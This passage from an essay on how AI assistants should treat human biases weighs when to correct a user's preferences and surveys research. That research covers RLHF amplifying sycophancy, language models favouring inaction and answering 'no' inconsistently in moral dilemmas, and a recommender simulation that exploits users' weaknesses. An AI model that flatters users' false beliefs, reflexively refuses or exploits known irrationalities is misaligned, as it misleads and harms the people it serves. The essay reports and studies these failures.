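Asking the user is different because it changes p. Suppose again that p is 0.6 and the only possible correction is permanent. Suppose also that users, when asked, correctly say whether a preference is a bias or a value nine times in ten. If the user disowns the preference, p rises to 0.93 and the assistant corrects it. If the user stands by it, the assistant leaves it alone. Asking reduces the expected loss from 0.6 to 0.42, so it is worthwhile if the loss from the user's time and annoyance is less than 0.18.

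If people were right only eight times in ten, disowning the preference would raise p only to 0.86. The assistant would then leave the preference alone whatever the user said, so asking once would be useless. This is one reason to ask the person with the fruit and the cake on several days.

This caution could turn into status quo bias, which Bostrom and Ord warn about. They argue that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep things as they are, since a change may also turn out better than expected. An assistant that used a ratio of nine for every preference would preserve many faults. It could check the ratio by asking whether the user would want to acquire the preference if they did not already have it. Few hikers would want to acquire the habit of jumping at ropes, but many people who love woodland would regret never having loved it.

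A more basic limit of the formula is that an assistant cannot infer p from behaviour without some normative assumption about what counts as a mistake. In some cases there may be no fact for p to describe, as with Joe, who wants cake in the cafeteria and regrets it at the mirror. The formula helps when an assistant does not know which of two claims about what someone wants is true, but not when neither is true yet.

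### Six cases

| Case | Belief, threshold or end? | Do the old costs still hold? | Who is harmed now? | Disowned once informed? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping at a rope | Belief or threshold | In Arizona, not in Ireland | The hiker, on a narrow ledge | Yes, as a dislike of ropes | Correct the record; change the reflex only on request |
| Sweet food | End, with an old setting for how much | Not where food is plentiful | The eater, in large amounts | Often the amount, seldom the liking | Keep the liking; offer reversible help with the amount |
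| Endowment effect | Misjudgment or attachment | Unclear | Owners who miss good trades | Depends on the item | Inform investors; leave keepsakes alone |
| Retribution | End for some, means for others | Partly | People who suffer the punishment | By some | Delay and inform; no verdict on desert |
| Incest aversion | Inherited feeling, sometimes also a principle | Partly | Hardly anyone, by the feeling itself | The feeling rarely, the condemnation sometimes | Keep the feeling; question condemnation that rests on it alone |
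| Partiality to one's own children | End | Irrelevant to its worth | Other children, in some settings | Rarely | Keep it; limit it where others have a claim to fairness |

The rope is the easiest case because the hiker immediately disowns the supposed dislike of ropes, so the assistant can correct its records with almost no risk. Weakening the reflex is riskier, even in Ireland, because the hiker may later take a holiday in Arizona, where there are rattlesnakes.

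The assistant has to distinguish a user's liking for sweet food from the amount they eat. A user who moves biscuits to a high shelf wants to eat fewer of them, and can easily reverse that correction. Stronger measures may do unexpected harm. Bostrom and Sandberg cite research linking weight loss to shorter lives, and suggest that an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer than a weaker appetite. Under Dearnaley's rule, the assistant could ignore a slice of birthday cake but raise the subject after a diagnosis of diabetes. If the user understands the risk and still prefers the cake, the assistant should stop there under Yudkowsky's rule for friends.

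The endowment effect can reflect either attachment or error. Bostrom and Ord suggest that students who were slow to swap a mug may have grown fond of it, which would not be a mistake. They also describe an experiment in which people imagined inheriting money and choosing how to invest it. An investment became much more popular when the story said that much of the money was already in it, although switching cost almost nothing. Fondness can't explain a preference for an imaginary investment, so this looks like an error. An assistant could ask someone who holds shares only to make money whether they would buy the same shares today, but it should not ask this about a dead parent's letters. For an ordinary mug, the four questions do not show whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the right price, so the assistant can leave the owner to decide.

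Retribution harms someone other than the user, so the user's approval is not enough to justify helping with revenge. Some users, like Fred, would reject their anger if they saw what was driving it. For them, a day's delay before sending a furious letter is useful and easy to reverse. Others learn everything about how anger evolved and still believe that the guilty deserve to suffer. Answering the questions does not settle whether they are right, because p would have to be the probability that desert does not matter, which is the point in dispute. An assistant can decline to carry out the punishment without trying to change the belief.

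A person's own aversion to incest does not need correcting, because it does them almost no harm, hardly anyone wants to lose it, and contraception has reduced the genetic danger without eliminating it. Condemning Julie and Mark, however, could harm them, and someone whose only objection is disgust may judge them less harshly after learning what shapes that disgust. An assistant advising on the law should also apply the principle of Chesterton's fence, because the taboo may protect relatives from coercion. Answering the questions does not determine whether the siblings did anything wrong.

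### Partiality to one's own children

Parents' love for their children has one of the clearest evolutionary explanations of any human attitude, yet few people would want an AI system to correct it. This love is an end in itself, so its evolutionary function does not determine its worth. If it were only a means of spreading genes, an assistant should tell adoptive parents that loving their children is a mistake.

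A mother would also have loved a different child if the hospital had mixed up the babies. Joe Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked equally well for any conclusion, as when a gifted speaker could convince an audience of anything. He notes that attachment to a family or a home town is partly like this too. Rejecting every such attachment would mean rejecting most love. A mother can accept that she would have loved another baby and still have good reason to love and care for the child she has.

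Informed parents rarely reject their love for their child, and losing it would be a disaster for both parent and child. If losing that love were 99 times worse than keeping a bias, p, the probability that the love is a bias, would have to exceed 0.99 before an assistant tried to weaken it. The reversal test does not change this conclusion, because a parent would refuse to love the child less or more whether or not the present amount was ideal.

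Harm to other people is a better reason for limits. A head teacher who gives her son the last place at a popular school takes it from another child, whose parents love them just as much. Dearnaley describes fairness as a bargain in which people respect each other's efforts for their families, provided those efforts do not directly conflict. On this view, the head teacher may help her son with his homework, but someone else should decide on admissions. Her assistant can fully preserve her love for her son and still refuse to alter the waiting list. An assistant that served several competing families would have even more reason to refuse, since it could not give all their children the same place.

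How parents should divide their spending between their own children and strangers is harder to settle. In one of Joe Carlsmith's examples, Denny is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano, although he knows that the same money could save several lives through a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. But if the piano were for his daughter, he could also picture her face when it didn't arrive, and this might change his mind again, so his answer may depend on which scene he imagines last.

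Answering the four questions here identifies the goal, shows that its history is irrelevant and reveals the harm to strangers, but it does not determine how to weigh that harm against the daughter's disappointment. An assistant could tell Denny what the money would do in each case, suggest that he wait a week because a donation is hard to take back, and mention that he could rent a piano in the meantime. If he then bought the piano, the assistant would have no basis for recording the purchase as a mistake.

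## How AI systems trained on human judgments treat human biases

An assistant that mentions malaria to a man buying a piano will annoy some users. Developers train today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on what people like to read, so training may teach an assistant to avoid such subjects.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

From people's choices between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices:

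P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the noisy choice model for two options, and it counts whatever raters like as reward. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal result as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability · exp(β · r)

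where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a hiker sends a chatbot a photograph of a viper and says it is a harmless grass snake. Before this training, the model agrees 40 per cent of the time and corrects the hiker otherwise. The raters know little about snakes and prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, so that answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained model agrees half the time. With β at 5, it agrees 84 per cent of the time, although the raters preferred agreement only 60 per cent of the time.

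Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases it exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the strength of training. The bias toward agreement comes from the raters, and training amplifies it. The effect is small if the original model was already very likely to correct the user. A model that agreed about the viper only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 7 per cent with β at 5. But strong training can increase sycophancy even when raters prefer corrections on average, if a few flattering answers score extremely high.

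In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making sycophancy worse. But developers can measure sycophancy only if they know which of a user's beliefs are false. They can check beliefs about vipers, but not the belief that cruel people deserve to suffer.

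### How much flattery raters reward

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the lean toward agreement in three collections of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 answers, its grades matched the majority view of three human judges 92 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, among answers to moral and interpersonal claims that the model considered invalid.

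| Collection | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Leaving ties aside, raters in the first two collections chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time, close to the six in ten of the viper example. But much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They add that a model could still learn from justified agreement that agreeing is generally rewarded. The differences between the collections suggest that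 raters' preference for agreement depends on who they are and what they are asked to do, so developers may be able to reduce it by choosing and instructing raters differently.

The grader had a separate label for claims that rest on faith or values, which it did not judge as true or false. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide which claims are values before anyone can count cases of flattery. A learner will leave "offenders should suffer" uncorrected if it classes the statement as a value, but will check the evidence if it reads it as a claim about deterrence.

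### Doing nothing and saying no

Besides flattering users, models can have a bias that resembles a human one but is stronger. People show omission bias when they judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

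The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to do anything. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it only required carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25 per cent of the time on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. A researcher who tested only dilemmas where altruism required no action would have overestimated how altruistic the models were.

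The models also tended to answer "no". For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave an important call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas like this one, adapted from the forum Reddit, rewording the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in two preregistered studies with 474 and 491 participants.

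They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version fine-tuned for use as a chatbot had strong biases of both kinds. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the chatbot fine-tuning caused the biases, but the comparison covers only one family of models and does not separate the raters' influence from the rest of that fine-tuning. Ratings could plausibly miss such a fault because a rater who compares two answers to one question never sees how the model would answer the same question with its wording reversed, and each "no" may look prudent on its own. Maier told Dolan that developers need tests from cognitive psychology to find these inconsistencies.

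*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 218 scenarios. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times to whether the driver should speak up leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second, so it is favoring inaction rather than applying a consistent view about whether the deer should be killed.

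Among eight models, the share of scenarios with two such answers ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family; for Llama 3.1, the rate was 49 per cent in the smaller model and 11 per cent in the larger. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended acting in both versions of 23 per cent of the scenarios, which is just as inconsistent. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced omission bias on average, while asking them to argue against their first answer increased it.

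These rates are probably higher than a typical user would encounter, because the researchers kept only scenarios that divided a panel of simulated philosophers. They did not test people, so the study cannot show whether the models are more biased than people are. GPT-4o, one of the models in Cheung's study, showed the bias in only 6 per cent of the scenarios, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the choice of dilemmas.

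A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question may be favouring the word, its place in the list of options or the decision it stands for. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest apparent preferences for "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models seemed consistent when the question was reversed, but favoured a particular verdict in a way this check could not reveal. Having models state their decisions in free text allowed Huang to measure their views separately from the yes-or-no format. A developer who tried to remove a bias towards "no" from an advice system might therefore be correcting something that matters only in questionnaires.

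Other biases may already be in the text that models learn from. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) considers choices between lotteries. Models, like people, give small probabilities too much weight when they read a description of the odds. The paper suggests that scientific studies contribute to this, because they describe in detail how biased people choose, and models can reproduce those descriptions.

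### Expecting people to reason too well

A model can have biases and still be bad at recognising them in people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 could predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that real participants had answered. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions of how monkeys would choose were closer to the human choices than its predictions for people were.

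The researchers also tested the reverse task, inferring preferences from choices. Models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, someone who takes that sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who takes it over one. GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking in an earlier experiment. People also interpret each other as nearly perfect choosers, even though they do not choose that way themselves.

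Armstrong suggests that a learner could trust people's ordinary judgments of one another. Some models have already acquired much of this shared way of judging, including the error of expecting people to choose by average payoff. Suppose a user pays £5 for a 1 per cent chance of £300, which is worth £3 on average. A learner that makes this error must conclude that the other £2 paid for something the user enjoys, such as the excitement. But the user may have given the small chance too much weight. In that case the learner would record a mistake as a value, and most people who checked its reasoning would find it natural.

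Newer models have made similar errors in games. In "guess the number", players choose a number from 0 to 100, and in one common version the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly, everyone would choose 0. But if the average is 36, the winning number is 24. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models often lost such games because they expected too much logic from their opponents, whether they were first-year students or experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the five models tested.

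Models that reason at length before answering also make more rational choices themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that their decisions under risk were close to those of a perfectly rational agent, while conversational models were harder to predict. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, unless told otherwise, reasoning models choose the highest expected gain and show little of the human tendency to weigh losses more than gains. An assistant built on such a model could not detect its user's aversion to losses by working out what it would do in the user's place.

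Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium products, such as two jars of jam, in 140,000 trials. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was a treat than when it was a routine replacement. People shift in the same direction. The study tested the theory that they do so because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price, but only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes.

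Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the models less sensitive to these prompts. It does help with gambles, perhaps because gambles come with numbers that a model can multiply, whereas no calculation settles whether jam is a luxury. The result means that a value learner can correctly predict that a shopper will pick the expensive jam and still be wrong about what would change the shopper's mind.

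### Loss aversion in the objective, or values in writing

What should a developer who knows about these biases do with them? One approach is to build a bias into the training. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws on prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and often feel losses more strongly. It needs only single answers that people have marked good or bad. Apart from a scaling constant, it assigns them the values

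good answer: λ_D · σ(r − z)

bad answer: λ_U · σ(z − r)

Here r measures how much more likely training has made the answer, z is the reference point, and σ is the S-shaped function that turned score differences into probabilities above. Training raises the total value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Setting λ_U above λ_D makes bad answers count for more, as losses do for people. Developers can also use the weights just to balance a collection with many more good answers than bad ones, so the method permits loss aversion without requiring it.

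Suppose a new trail has a 60 per cent chance of being one unit better for the hiker than the usual one and a 40 per cent chance of being one unit worse. On average it is better by 0.2, but if losses count double, its value is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. An assistant that maximises value as the hiker feels it will recommend the old trail. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation implies this target reading when λ_U is higher, because the distortion is part of what the training maximises. A learner could use the same psychology for the evidence reading by estimating how much the hiker exaggerates losses, removing the exaggeration and recommending the new trail. That would be right if the hiker overestimates how bad a dull walk will feel, but wrong if a loss really does hurt twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

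The other approach is to write down how a model should weigh what users want now against what is good for them later. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It allows for people relying on Claude for some things, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to be sycophantic and say that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

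Both documents mostly imply the evidence reading, since they treat a request as a sign of what someone wants and allow for the person's other aims. If the person with the fruit and the cake asks at midnight where to buy cake, the model might mention the morning's plan and then name a bakery. Anthropic's concern with long-term interests also partly reflects the mismatch reading, because a product can feed an evolved impulse all day. Neither approach permits the model to remove the impulse.

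Training a model on written values can still teach it to flatter. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make such a grader favour sycophantic answers, and found supportiveness, empathy and social harmony among them. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasised or played down these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the criteria emphasised them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The increase is modest and comes from a single model, but it shows that criteria emphasising values such as supportiveness can increase inappropriate agreement even when no human rater prefers flattery.

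*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers should not try to remove every cognitive bias from a model, since heuristics often work. It suggests keeping a bias if it is adaptive and functional, judged by how well it performs in the world. This standard is better than treating every departure from textbook reasoning as a fault. But a heuristic that works well for a product's seller may work badly for its buyer, so developers also have to say whose aims they are measuring performance against.

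### The recommender that learned people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that matter to people's preferences, such as its story, and five that work on their irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Each simulated user has a matching set of tastes and weaknesses. If Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the chance that the user watches to the end is

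exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

The user gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching a video and 0 from doing something else. This gain depends only on Δ_R², so tricks get a video watched without making it better. A user has a 52 per cent chance of finishing a good video with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6, and gains 5 from watching it. A worse video, with Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.05, has an 82 per cent chance of being finished but leaves the user 5 worse off. A system that picks the video more likely to be watched will choose the worse one.

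Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. A system with full information about the user got its videos watched about 77 per cent of the time and left the user about 2.4 units a day worse off. One that always chose the video the user would like best got its videos watched 46 per cent of the time and left the user about 3 units a day better off. Two other systems began with information about either the user's preferences or the user's weaknesses, and learned the rest by watching the user. The one that began with the preferences did the least harm, though it did more as it learned the weaknesses. The one that began with the weaknesses exploited them from the start and became less harmful as it learned the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values.

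Much of this follows from the assumptions. The formula treats tastes and weaknesses alike, so information about either was equally useful for getting videos watched, but only information about tastes could benefit the user. Whether users were harmed at all depends on the chosen break-even point, the squared distance at which watching stops being worthwhile, which was set at 0.1. A success rate of 77 per cent implies a total squared distance of about 0.26, or roughly 0.13 each for tastes and weaknesses, which is just above that point. If the alternative to watching had been a little duller, with the break-even point at 0.15, users of the exploitative system would have come out slightly ahead.

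The simulation illustrates how a model of someone's biases can be used to help or exploit them. A learner needs a model of temptation to infer that Alice wanted the vegetarian café when she gave in at the donut shop, and the same model predicts where she will give in next. An assistant could use that prediction to suggest a street without a donut shop, and an advertiser could use it to decide where to put a sign.

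Gorman and Armstrong would avoid the problem by having systems learn values directly, instead of first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. Direct questions can help, but people's answers are biased too, and a system that also learns from behaviour still needs some account of people's mistakes. It may also be impossible to keep systems from learning about those mistakes. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers used simple machine learning models to predict people's choices between gambles. If *Mimicry without understanding* is right, a language model has already learned much of the psychological literature on bias from its training text.

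Evidence from current models gives the worry some support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite flattery. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, although nobody had told the models to exploit anyone. But the profiles described the users and did not list their biases. Earlier conversation with a different person also increased agreement, so part of the effect may come from any personal context.

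A more direct test would give two otherwise identical assistants the same users, tell only one assistant about the users' biases, and ask the users months later whose advice they were glad to have had. The test should also vary what the assistants are trained to maximise. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, one system left users 2.4 units a day worse off and another left them 3 units a day better off, although both had all the information they needed about the user's tastes. The first was designed to get a video watched, and the second to find one the user would enjoy.
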